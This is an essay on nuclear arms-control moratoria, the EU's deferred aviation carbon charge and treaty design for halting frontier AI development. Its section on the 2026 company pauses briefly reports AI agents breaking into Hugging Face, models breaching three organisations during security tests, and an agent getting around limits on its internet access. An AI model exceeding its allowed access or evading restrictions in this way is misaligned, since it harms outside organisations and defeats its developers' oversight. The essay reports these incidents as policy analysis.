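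Five nuclear powers appear to have stopped producing fissile material for weapons without a treaty. The United States made its last plutonium for weapons in 1988 and announced a permanent end to production in 1992. Russia stopped using newly made plutonium in weapons in 1994, and Britain and France announced their own halts in 1995 and 1996. Outside experts believe China stopped around 1990, but it has never formally declared a halt. India, Pakistan and North Korea still produce fissile material for weapons.

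The five states gave up little by halting production. The United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of Cold War warheads and had more material than they could use, and plutonium decays so slowly that old stocks remain usable. China's halt is the most in doubt, because China is enlarging its arsenal and American officials suspect that its new fast reactors could supply the plutonium. No international inspectors are able to check.

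The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a case of restraint after a treaty broke down. Reagan and Gorbachev signed it in 1987 to eliminate their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew, as The Montreal Review's *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good* notes. The United States accused Russia of building and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied.

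President Putin then announced that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The United States tested a ground-launched missile of a formerly banned range within weeks of leaving the treaty. In 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines for exercises and announced plans to station others in Germany. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this pledge, citing the American deployments.

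The Russian moratorium formally lasted six years, but if NATO was right about the 9M729, it restrained Russia much less than that suggests. Russia also spent those years developing the missile it used before ending the moratorium, much as Soviet designers had kept working between 1958 and 1961.

### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have paused some of their own work, though not to wait for a treaty. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the suspension lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. In a post at the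 end of August, it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

These pauses are weak evidence about a halt. Each company stopped because of its own accidents and planned to resume when its own safeguards were ready, so the pauses didn't depend on what rivals did. The companies paused only some kinds of work and kept selling their existing models. The August pauses ended within weeks, so neither company risked being overtaken by a competitor for long. The pauses do show that a leading developer can stop part of its training quickly and restart it almost as quickly, which makes a halt easier both to begin and to abandon.

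### What separates long restraint from short

| Restraint | How long it lasted | Stated condition | What rivals did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test moratorium, 1958–61 | About 34 months | American: one year, unless the Soviet Union tested. Soviet, from 1959: until somebody else tested | Both sides abstained; France tested | The Soviet Union resumed |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | About 18 months | A series of end dates, open-ended if the United States joined | The United States carried out 23 tests by December 1986 | The Soviet Union resumed after the first American test of 1987 |
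| Test moratoria since the 1990s | 30 years or more for Russia, the United States and China | Now tied to what the others do | India, Pakistan and North Korea tested | Still in place, but under threat |
| Halts on fissile material for weapons | About 30 years or more | None that names a rival | India, Pakistan and North Korea went on producing | Still in place, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Russian moratorium on intermediate-range missiles | Six years, if Russia kept it | Until American missiles appeared in a region | The United States tested such missiles and sent launchers abroad | Russia dropped it in August 2025 |
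| Company pauses, August 2026 | Weeks | Better safeguards | Other companies continued | The companies resumed |

The stated conditions are a poor guide to how long restraint lasted, because governments decided when to resume testing mainly on other grounds. The Soviet Union broke Eisenhower's condition in the first week, but the United States still held back for almost three years. The American test of April 1986 met Gorbachev's condition for resuming, but he waited another ten months. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed although neither the United States nor Britain had tested and France had stopped.

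How long restraint lasts seems to depend more on whether the government holding back still needed the forbidden activity, whether it could see others cheating, and whether resuming would hurt it.

The record of when states held back from nuclear testing best fits how much they needed the tests. Soviet designers were working on new kinds of warheads in 1961, and by 1986 Soviet generals were complaining about falling behind. The United States and Russia had less need to test in the 1990s, when they had large, mature arsenals and more plutonium than they wanted. North Korea, which had no proven weapon, tested six times between 2006 and 2017 despite sanctions and even though other countries were certain to notice.

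India's and Pakistan's restraint is harder to explain. Neither has tested since 1998, although both have far less test data than the older nuclear powers and so presumably had more to gain from testing again. The consequences of resuming tests explain India's restraint better than Pakistan's. India won access to the world's civil nuclear trade in 2008 partly because of its voluntary moratorium. Pakistan has no comparable deal to lose, although a new test would invite new sanctions.

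Monitoring matters less than advocates of inspection might hope. Moscow could easily tell that the United States was testing in 1986, and those tests helped end the Soviet moratorium. The halts in fissile material production have lasted for decades, though no international inspectors have checked Russia's or China's. Good monitoring helps when both sides are abstaining and each would resume if it suspected the other of cheating. That was true from 1958 to 1961, when doubts about underground tests weakened the moratorium, and it is true again now that the United States has accused China of testing.

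In 1961 the United States resumed nuclear testing only ten days after the president's order, because it had kept its programme ready. It has now gone more than 30 years without a test, and American officials have estimated that preparing a fully instrumented one would take two to three years. The long moratorium has probably made resuming harder, which in turn helps the moratorium last. This also means that a moratorium is most fragile in its early years.

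Half a dozen cases are too few to prove any of this. It is easy to conclude in hindsight that a government that kept its moratorium did not need to test. Both long halts also began as the Cold War ended, and better relations between Washington and Moscow might explain them just as well as spare plutonium does.

### Why AI may fit the short cases

A country that halts AI development alone gives up something it badly wants. Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing for 18 months while the United States kept testing, and at the end the Soviet Union could still destroy any attacker. The leader in AI has a smaller margin, since Scher and colleagues expect a lone American pause to gain six months, only a third as long as Gorbachev held out. American generals and intelligence officials would probably complain as Chervov did, but much sooner.

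More money is also at stake with AI. Nuclear tests earned governments nothing, and stopping them saved money. Under a halt on AI, companies losing customers to foreign rivals would join the generals in pressing for repeal.

Resuming would also be easy, because a company whose chips and engineers were still at work could begin a large training run within weeks of a change in the law. In that respect, a halt that leaves AI in use looks more like the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61, when laboratories kept designing weapons, than like the current American one.

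A training run produces nothing like the seismic signal of an underground nuclear test, but AI companies release their products, so a rival's progress would soon be visible. The country that had halted would then know it was falling behind without necessarily knowing what the rival was training in secret.

Supporters of a halt can reply that whether a country needs superintelligence depends on what its leaders believe. If they came to think that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would have no use for one, and a halt might last as the fissile material halts have. It would also help if they considered existing AI good enough, as American officials considered their warheads in 1993. But the United States stopped testing when it was far ahead, and the moratoria made it harder for others to close the gap. If the leading country in AI halted alone, its rivals could catch up, which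 would give it a reason to resume that the United States did not have in the 1990s.

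## Tying national restraint to what others do

The nuclear moratoria showed that governments often ignore the conditions they attach to their own restraint. A country that halted AI development alone would probably still attach conditions. Its legislators would want a way out if a rival pulled ahead, and the rival might be more willing to stop if it knew what it would get in return. A reciprocity condition has to specify what the country promises, which act by others would change that promise, who judges whether the act has happened and on what evidence, and how the country would respond. It might resume all development, match only what its rival did, or suspend its limits while officials review them.

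### Who has to move first

The simplest promise is to stay halted whatever other countries do. The permanent ban on superintelligence in Sanders's bill is an example. A rival cannot end such a halt by provocation, but it also gets no reward for joining, because the restraint continues either way.

A country can also hold back until a rival acts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. That gives the rival a reason to abstain, but only if it has already stopped. If the rival is still training large models when the law takes effect, it has already met the condition for ending the halt.

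MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A both require restraint only once others join. A government risks nothing by making such a promise, but nobody stops anything while talks are stalled.

A country can also pass a measure and then suspend it to give talks a chance, with a snapback that restores it if they fail by a set date. The suspended measure serves as a threat, but the activity it would restrict continues in the meantime, so the side that wants to carry on gains from every month of talks.

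### The American testing law of 1992

The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment resembled a phased plan. It stopped American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more over the next three years or so, and banned underground tests after 30 September 1996. Senator Mark Hatfield's text, printed in the Congressional Record, also required the president to plan for a multilateral test ban by the same date, so that the national ban and the treaty would begin at the same time.

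Legislators disagreed about what should end the U.S. ban on nuclear testing. The House had passed a one-year moratorium that would end if the former Soviet Union tested. Hatfield's text contained no exception. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992), the Senate adopted the amendment by 68 votes to 26 with an exception for a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics. The final law has a broader exception. In the U.S. Code, the ban applies "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", at which point it is lifted.

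India and Pakistan met that condition in May 1998, less than two years after the ban began. The law has not prevented an American test since then, but every president has kept the moratorium as a matter of policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). If Congress had kept the Senate's wording, the Indian and Pakistani tests would not have ended the ban, and it might still be in force.

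The phrase "a foreign state" was probably too broad, since a first test by a small nuclear power would give Washington little information about whether it needs to test its own warheads. The law also doesn't specify who judges whether a test has happened, what evidence is required or how large the explosion must be. Nor does it restore the ban if the other country stops testing.

India and Pakistan announced their 1998 nuclear tests, so nobody had to decide whether they had taken place. The American accusation that China secretly tested in June 2020 is much harder to settle. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported that the test-ban treaty organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that its monitors can detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, cited a signal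 of magnitude 2.75 recorded in Kazakhstan and said that a large underground cavity had probably muffled the explosion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence of a test and no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese site. China called the claim a pretext for resuming American tests.

The claim would make no legal difference, because the ban had already lapsed. American officials are still using it to justify matching China, so governments evidently look for justification in what other countries do even when the law does not require it. Governments also disagree about what counts as a test. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has said since 2019 that Russia conducted experiments that released some nuclear energy, which the United States interprets the test-ban treaty as forbidding.

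In November 2025, Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Jacky Rosen proposed a stricter clause in the U.S. Senate's *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025). Only foreign tests after the new law's enactment would count as a trigger, and a test would be considered explosive if it released any energy from a fission chain reaction. The president would have to give Congress 180 days' notice, with reasons. Congress would then have to approve the test by a joint resolution, with the votes of two-thirds of all senators. The resolution would get a fast track if the weapons laboratories and the military commander found a technical need, but not if the only reason was a foreign test.

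The bill still sets no standard of evidence for deciding that a foreign state has tested. Its definition of a test would include even a tiny explosion, which outsiders might never confirm. But a president would have to win the votes of 67 senators, which would make it harder to use a doubtful accusation as an excuse.

Changing a trigger while talks are under way can put the talks at risk. In 1996, a few months before the US ban on nuclear testing was due to begin, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed an amendment that would have made it easier to test after the deadline. The Clinton administration replied in a letter, printed in the Congressional Record, that the amendment risked "delaying or derailing" the treaty negotiations.

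### The EU's deferred charge on long-haul flights

The European Union has the best-documented case of a measure suspended to give talks a chance. In 2008 it decided to bring all flights to and from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) into its Emissions Trading System, in which companies buy an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Other countries objected to Europe charging their airlines. According to an industry letter published by Avionews, the US Congress acted to keep American airlines out of the scheme, and foreign retaliation put billions of euros of European aircraft sales at risk.

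In 2012 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to "stop the clock" for one year on applying the EU's emissions trading system to flights to and from other continents, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, negotiated a global scheme. The campaign group T&E asked the European Parliament to ensure the clock restarted automatically. Legislators instead extended the exemption repeatedly, to the end of 2023 and then to the end of 2026, according to EASA's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

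In 2016 the talks at ICAO produced CORSIA, under which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset part of their own emissions. It is much weaker than the European system. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, put the price of a CORSIA credit at $10 to $22 a tonne, compared with €66 to €93 for an EU allowance. Under CORSIA, airlines pay only for emissions above 85% of the 2019 level.

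When the EU last extended the exemption, it set out what would end it. The Commission had to assess by 1 July 2026 whether CORSIA had been strengthened enough to fit the Paris climate agreement, and whether participating countries produced more than 70% of international aviation emissions. If not, the Commission had to propose extending the ETS "as appropriate" to flights leaving Europe, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. The exemption would also expire on 31 December 2026, bringing back the charge on all long-haul flights in January 2027 unless legislators intervened.

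This clause is much better than the American one because it names a judge, sets a deadline and a numerical test, and has an automatic consequence. It also gave everyone affected a reason to influence the result. In a paper to the Council of the EU (2026), some member states asked that the Commission's review remain "firmly within its evaluative remit", in effect asking the Commission to judge CORSIA without acting on its findings. Airline groups that had once regarded CORSIA as inadequate began to call for strengthening it, in Brazzola's view to avoid the European charge. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that industry executives also asked the Commission not to let the exemption lapse while legislators negotiated.

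The Commission published its review on 17 July 2026 and found that CORSIA had failed the tests. Euronews (2026) had reported in June that CORSIA covered only about 60% of emissions, short of the 70% the test required. Yet the Commission proposed to charge only departing flights that land within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, starting in 2029, and to review CORSIA again in 2032. The charge would apply to flights to Istanbul and Dubai but not to New York or Beijing.

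GreenAir News reports that the campaign group T&E estimates the proposal would cover about 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Brazzola's figure for a charge on all departures is roughly 80 million. The proposal also leaves out China, India and Brazil, which have not joined CORSIA and are a large part of the reason it failed the 70% test. Brazzola attributes the boundary to the political difficulty of charging routes to the United States and China. Those two countries led the opposition that got the original charge suspended.

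The terms of the next review are even more lenient. If the Commission judges CORSIA successful in 2032, the European charge would shrink to cover only flights within Europe and to a few neighbouring countries. If CORSIA fails again, the Commission "may consider" charging all departing flights. The SASHA Coalition, a campaign group, points out in its *EU ETS proposal* that success is the only outcome with a concrete consequence.

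The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. ICAO objects that it would undermine CORSIA, the global scheme, and charge airlines twice, although the Commission has offered to deduct what they pay under CORSIA. *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* (Corry, 2026) reported on 2 December that Saudi Arabia opposed the extension at an ICAO conference in Montréal, with support from Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt. If legislators don't agree by the end of the year, the old law would bring the full charge back in January, against the wishes of the Commission, which wrote the milder proposal.

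The one-year pause has therefore lasted 14 years, during which airlines have paid the EU nothing for their long-haul emissions. Defenders of the deferral can fairly say that there might have been no global scheme without it, and that the threat of the charge kept some pressure on ICAO. But the snapback was weakest against the countries whose cooperation mattered most. A government that suspended a national AI halt to negotiate with China should expect the same difficulty. If the talks failed, it would have to stop its own companies just when they could say that China had refused to stop.

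A threat to restore a suspended measure that hurts the other side, such as a chip export control, would be more credible than a threat to restore a suspended halt, because the government would lose less by following through. American chipmakers would still lose sales, and China might retaliate, as other countries did over the aviation charge.

### Company pledges that depend on competitors

AI companies have started to write similar conditions into their safety rules. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Even then, the first version allowed it to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor, and the second allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.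 Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change has a reasonable defence. A company that stops while a less careful one continues may lose its influence over the technology without making it safer, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, only the leader has room to pause. But if every company adopted the same rule, it would bind at most one of them, because only one can have a significant lead, and in a close race it would bind none. Each company would also be judging its own lead while knowing little about its competitors' unreleased models.

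The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

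This clause is a form of matching with a floor, and the announcement lets outsiders object. But the least careful developer sets the floor. If three companies' safeguards rated 10, 9 and 3 on some scale, and the two careful companies both had this clause, each could move down to just above 3 without breaking its rule. Only the judgement about overall risk could prevent this, and each company makes that judgement itself. If the reckless developer had published its model's weights, they could not be recalled, so the condition for lowering safeguards could stay met permanently.

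Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", from September 2026, combines two of the arrangements. It sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone, but the other two depend on competitors and governments. Admitting outside evaluators does little harm to a company's competitive position, whereas slowing down could do a lot. The first step may still help with the others, because evaluators who know what a company is building could give its competitors evidence they would believe.

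### How well a government can see the trigger

If a condition for ending a national halt is easy to observe, it is also easy to use as an excuse. AI companies release new models all the time, so a government that wanted to end its halt could point to almost any foreign release. Secret training is closer to what a government should worry about, but a condition that requires proof of it may never take effect.

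A calculation with assumed numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a rival has agreed to stop, and there is a 10% chance each year that it trains a forbidden model in secret. A government that acts on weak evidence catches 80% of violations, but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the years in which the rival is honest. When it does raise an alarm, the chance that the rival has really cheated is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 47%.

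If a government's monitoring raises a false alarm in 10% of the years when the other side complies, the chance of at least one false alarm over five such years is about 41%. A government that demands strong evidence might raise a false alarm in only 1% of those years, which would cut the five-year chance to about 5%, but it might also catch only 30% of violations. If it starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the other side is cheating, its alarms would be right about 77% of the time, and a year without an alarm would lower its estimate only to about 7%.

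Better monitoring improves both figures, but it is harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear tests. If an Nvidia H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, a thousand of them would take 29 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft, using about as much electricity as a thousand homes. A site of that size would be easy to hide among ordinary data centres. Even if analysts found it, they would have to show that the chips were training a new model rather than running an existing one.

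How long it takes to establish a violation also matters. The United States did not publicly accuse China over the June 2020 explosion until February 2026, more than five and a half years later. If a government took a tenth of that time to establish that a rival had broken an AI limit, most of a seven-month lead would be gone.

### A sample clause

The following is an example clause for a country that halts alone. The named judge and the expiry date come from the European case, and the vote comes from the Cortez Masto bill.

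A country could tie its own restraint to what others do by passing a law that bans anyone in the country from carrying out a training run above 10^24 FLOP but allows exceptions if another country goes further. The law would set a reference level equal to the measured ability of the country's best AI system on the day the law takes effect. A panel of seven experts with no financial ties to AI companies would decide whether a developer in a listed country has trained a system above that level. A finding would need five votes, and the panel would have to publish its reasons. The government would then notify the listed country, which would have 60 days to reply, admit inspectors or stop. After 60 days, the legislature could vote to let domestic developers train systems up to the level the panel found. If it did not vote, the 10^24 FLOP limit would remain. Any such permission would end after 12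 months unless the panel repeated its finding and the legislature voted again.

The clause uses a level of ability because a rival that has not stopped would breach a simple ban on large training runs on the first day. The rival would still reach the reference level eventually, without breaking any promise. If the country leads by seven months, that would take seven months at the rival's full pace and 14 at half pace. The rival's progress would therefore limit how long the halt could last. Setting the reference level a year of progress higher would extend the limit to 19 or 38 months, but the country would be a year behind by the time the panel could act.

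The panel could also fail to make a finding when it should. It could test any model a foreign company released, as CAISI tested DeepSeek's, but a company could keep its best model for internal use and release a weaker one. The panel would then depend on intelligence reports, some of which it could not publish, and three members who found the reports unconvincing could block a finding. A developer could also train its model on rented chips in a country not on the list. The law could cover companies wherever they operate, but investigators would then have to trace who had rented which chips.

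Notice periods protect against false alarms but use up the lead. The 180-day period in the Cortez Masto bill suits nuclear testing because preparing a test takes years. In AI, it would use up almost all of a seven-month lead, so the sample clause gives only 60 days. Sixty days may be too short for inspectors to visit a site and check how its owners have used the chips.

Paragraph 5 allows matching, which is simple with nuclear tests because a country can answer one explosion with another. But developers cannot predict exactly how capable a model will be before they train it, so an attempt to match could easily overshoot, and the rival might then see it as an attempt to take the lead. The snapback in paragraph 6 can forbid the next training run, but the models that companies trained during those 12 months would still exist, so the frontier would be more advanced when the limit returned.

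The legislature could also ignore the clause and repeal the whole law by an ordinary vote. Supporters of the halt might still consider the panel useful, because a majority that wanted to resume development would have to act without a finding from the panel, or against one. Opponents could argue that a panel that is slow to issue findings makes a failing policy look officially justified.

The clause's largest omission is that it offers the rival nothing in return for stopping. An added paragraph could fix this by changing the trigger once a listed country adopted a similar limit and let inspectors check it. The panel would then look for a forbidden training run instead of a system above the reference level, and each country would have a reason to keep the other's halt in place. But this would depend on the inspection arrangements that the two countries had failed to agree on in the talks.

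## Time limits and renewal

A halt can also end on a fixed date, whatever rivals have done. Drafters might put the expiry date in a national law that imposes a halt while the country waits for a treaty, or in the treaty itself. Either way, they also have to decide what happens if renewal talks fail.

### Who benefits when talks fail

If the limits expire unless every party agrees to renew them, any party can end them by refusing, whereas if they continue until every party agrees to lift them, the party that most wants the halt to last can keep them in place. Drafters can also leave the decision to a majority or to a smaller group, such as the United States and China.

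The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the problem by requiring its members to decide by majority, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. They could not choose to let it expire. In 1995 they made it permanent.

The more parties that must agree to renew a treaty, the more likely it is to lapse. Suppose a treaty binds China and the 32 members of NATO, and each government independently has a 98% chance of agreeing to renew it. If all 33 must agree, the chance of renewal is only about 51%, but if the United States and China decide alone, it is 96%. The halt is much less likely to end if the limits continue until every party agrees to lift them. Even if each government had a 90% chance of wanting to lift the limits, the chance that all 33 would want to is only about 3%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because many smaller allies would probably follow Washington.

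### A sunset on a national halt

In the United States, a national halt with no expiry date would last until Congress repealed it. The House, the Senate or the president could block a repeal, although two-thirds of both chambers can override a veto. If the halt had an expiry date, any of the three could block its renewal, subject to the same override. Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber not only to pass a halt over Trump's veto, but also for every renewal that a president vetoed.

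The argument for a short sunset is that it makes a halt easier to pass. A legislator who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous might accept a year's halt as a precaution but refuse a permanent one. Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests a year at a time. Finke similarly argues that governments may change their minds about AI quickly and will prefer treaties that leave them a plausible way out.

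A halt that is easy to pass once may be hard to keep renewing. The START treaty took nine years to negotiate. A one-year halt would need eight renewals to cover negotiations that long, and if each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the halt would have about a 43% chance of lasting the full nine years.

Opponents of a short sunset reply that rivals would know how long to wait. A rival could keep training models and put off any decision about a treaty until the last few weeks. If export controls on chips expired on the same date, the rival could also wait for the controls to end instead of making concessions.

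That reply is weaker if the halt comes without such pressure, because a halt with no end date would give the rival even more time. An end date might also encourage a treaty, since a rival that feared American development would have a reason to sign before that development resumed. But this works only if the United States would still be ahead when the halt ended. If it began with a seven-month lead and the rival kept working at full pace, a six-month halt would leave the United States one month ahead, while a 12-month halt would leave it five months behind. An end date can therefore work as a deadline for rivals, but probably only if the halt is shorter than most treaty talks.

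### Finke's five-year treaty

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, published a paper in July 2026 on how a treaty limiting AI should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign it, that it caps the computing used to train a model, and that some countries outside it have a much weaker but still significant ability to develop frontier AI. In his scenario, the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, and they expect unrestricted development to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth.

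Under such a treaty, governments can raise the cap once a relaxation condition is met, and the treaty ends permanently once what Finke calls a termination condition is met. He surveyed nine earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specified when its purpose would be achieved and it could end. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before then.

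He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: whether a condition shows that the danger has really been dealt with, even when companies try to meet it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it unmet.
- Preservation of sovereignty: how much freedom governments keep to change their minds. Finke thinks governments with too little freedom are more likely to cheat.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
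- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The criteria appear here in Finke's order of importance, which depends on his assumptions. Governments that feared AI more would care less about the last three, and those that expected larger benefits would care more about accuracy.

Finke grades seven types of condition as follows.

| What has to happen before limits loosen | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
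|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified; the treaty has no relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| AI-related incidents stop | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Governments create a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Preparedness improves enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
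| Governments meet a condition they will write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A treaty with no condition for relaxing it suits people who think some kinds of AI should never exist. Under general treaty law, all the parties could still agree to end it, and Finke treats their unanimous consent as a rough sign that the danger has passed. He rates the precedent for such treaties as medium in his table but low in his text.

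Governments could count incidents during a halt because existing AI would stay in use. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. At that rate, governments would have to set an acceptable number instead of waiting for none. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose. Finke doubts that a period with few incidents under the limits would prove that development without them was safe, so his medium grade for accuracy seems generous.

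A global project would let governments slow development without fearing that a competitor would overtake them. They could easily verify that the project existed, but it might become so powerful that no government would want to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to join before the limits loosened, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

Preparedness includes both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It is the only condition Finke grades high for accuracy, but nobody has yet worked out how to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty, though governments might weigh the risks differently. Narrower tests can also mislead. Finke cites a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce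 harmful answers, and none got them on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore considers letting governments write the test later. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research but left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. For AI, he would instead apply the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them for governments to write later.

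One proposal is for a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to accept its proposals. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could agree to extend the treaty for two more years, or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

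The halt would end if negotiations stalled. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, without arguing that AI had become safe. Finke requires the parties' consent so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict, but a deadlock helps only the side that wants to resume. Expiry on a fixed date also scores low on accuracy, the criterion he considers most important. His recommendation has no rule for what happens if the parties still disagree after seven years.

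Finke's assumptions provide some support for a time limit. If reputation is the main reason to comply, a government forced to stay in the treaty might cheat, and a government that saw no way out might never sign. He suggests letting a subset of signatories approve the move to the next phase if unanimity seems unlikely. That would keep small countries from blocking the conditions, but if the subset included both the United States and China, each would still have a veto. If the cap instead stayed in place until the parties agreed on conditions, a government that wanted to resume development would have to bargain.

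### Unlimited duration with regular reviews

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Its Executive Council must hold a review conference three years after the agreement takes effect and every three years after that. Every party can attend, but amendments need a consensus of the Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. If a review fails, the limits stay in force.

Scher and colleagues took the idea of regular reviews partly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet every five years. They chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and think even three years may be too long. They leave the details of their suggested tests for lifting the limits open, but the tests include a record of progress in alignment, a consensus that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project.

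One argument against a short fixed term is that nobody knows how long alignment will take, so the halt might expire before the work was done. Leaders could end a longer halt early. But under the consensus rule, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place over the other's objection, and a government that could not get the limits loosened might then withdraw.

A fixed cap would also become less effective as training methods improved. At the threefold yearly gain used earlier, a training run at the cap five years into the agreement would be equivalent to one that used 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The coalition's technical body could lower the cap to compensate, but the Council could veto the change. Keeping the agreement in force by default would therefore keep the cap in place, but the cap might no longer provide the intended protection.

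ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* estimates that its first phase would work for 20 years, but its outline of the phases sets no date for that phase to end or be reviewed. Finke's treaty would last only about a third as long, even with its extension. MIRI's treaty would be reviewed six times in 20 years.

### Preparing for the end date

If a halt has an end date, developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare for larger training runs while it is still in force. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, so a company would have to start building by the end of the fourth year to be ready when a five-year treaty expired.

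At the growth rates in the earlier chip stockpile example, a developer's first training run after a five-year halt could use nearly 7,800 times the effective compute of its last one, compared with 216 times after a three-year halt. If research restrictions halved the pace of efficiency improvement, the five-year figure would still be about 500. In practice, old chips would wear out and a developer might not be able to use the whole stockpile at once, but the jump would probably still be very large.

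Finke notes that extending the limits to cover the preparations would make the limits harder to enforce. A data centre built for future training might look much like one built to run existing models. He also expects the end date to give interested groups an obvious moment to lobby governments against renewal. Companies that had invested in preparing for expiry would have more to lose from renewal, so the preparations would strengthen the lobby. Holding the renewal vote early would not help much, because companies would start preparing sooner if it failed.

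Governments might start to cheat before the date as well. Suppose that a year in which two countries both hold back is worth 3 to each, a year in which both race is worth 1, and a country that races secretly for a year while the other holds back gets 5. Each discovers the other's cheating by the end of the year and then races for good. Cheating in the last year of a treaty's term gains a country 2, but it costs 2 for every later year in which both would have held back. If each renewal lasts n years and has a probability π of passing, the expected number of such years is

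πn / (1 − π)

so holding back pays only if π is at least 1/(n + 1). The chance of renewal has to be at least one half for one-year renewals, one third for two-year renewals and one sixth for five-year renewals. By this measure, a longer extension than Finke's two years would make the treaty sturdier.

If both countries know that the treaty will not be renewed, neither has a reason to comply in the final year. Neither then has a reason to comply in the year before, and so on back to the start. This reasoning assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, where each country prefers to comply as long as the other does, both could comply until the last day.

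### How New START ran out

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in February 2021, days before it would have expired, and it then ran until February 2026. After that, they could keep binding limits only by negotiating a new agreement.

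The treaty had weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not allow inspections while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data. But both countries promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and for its last three years the limits depended largely on these promises.

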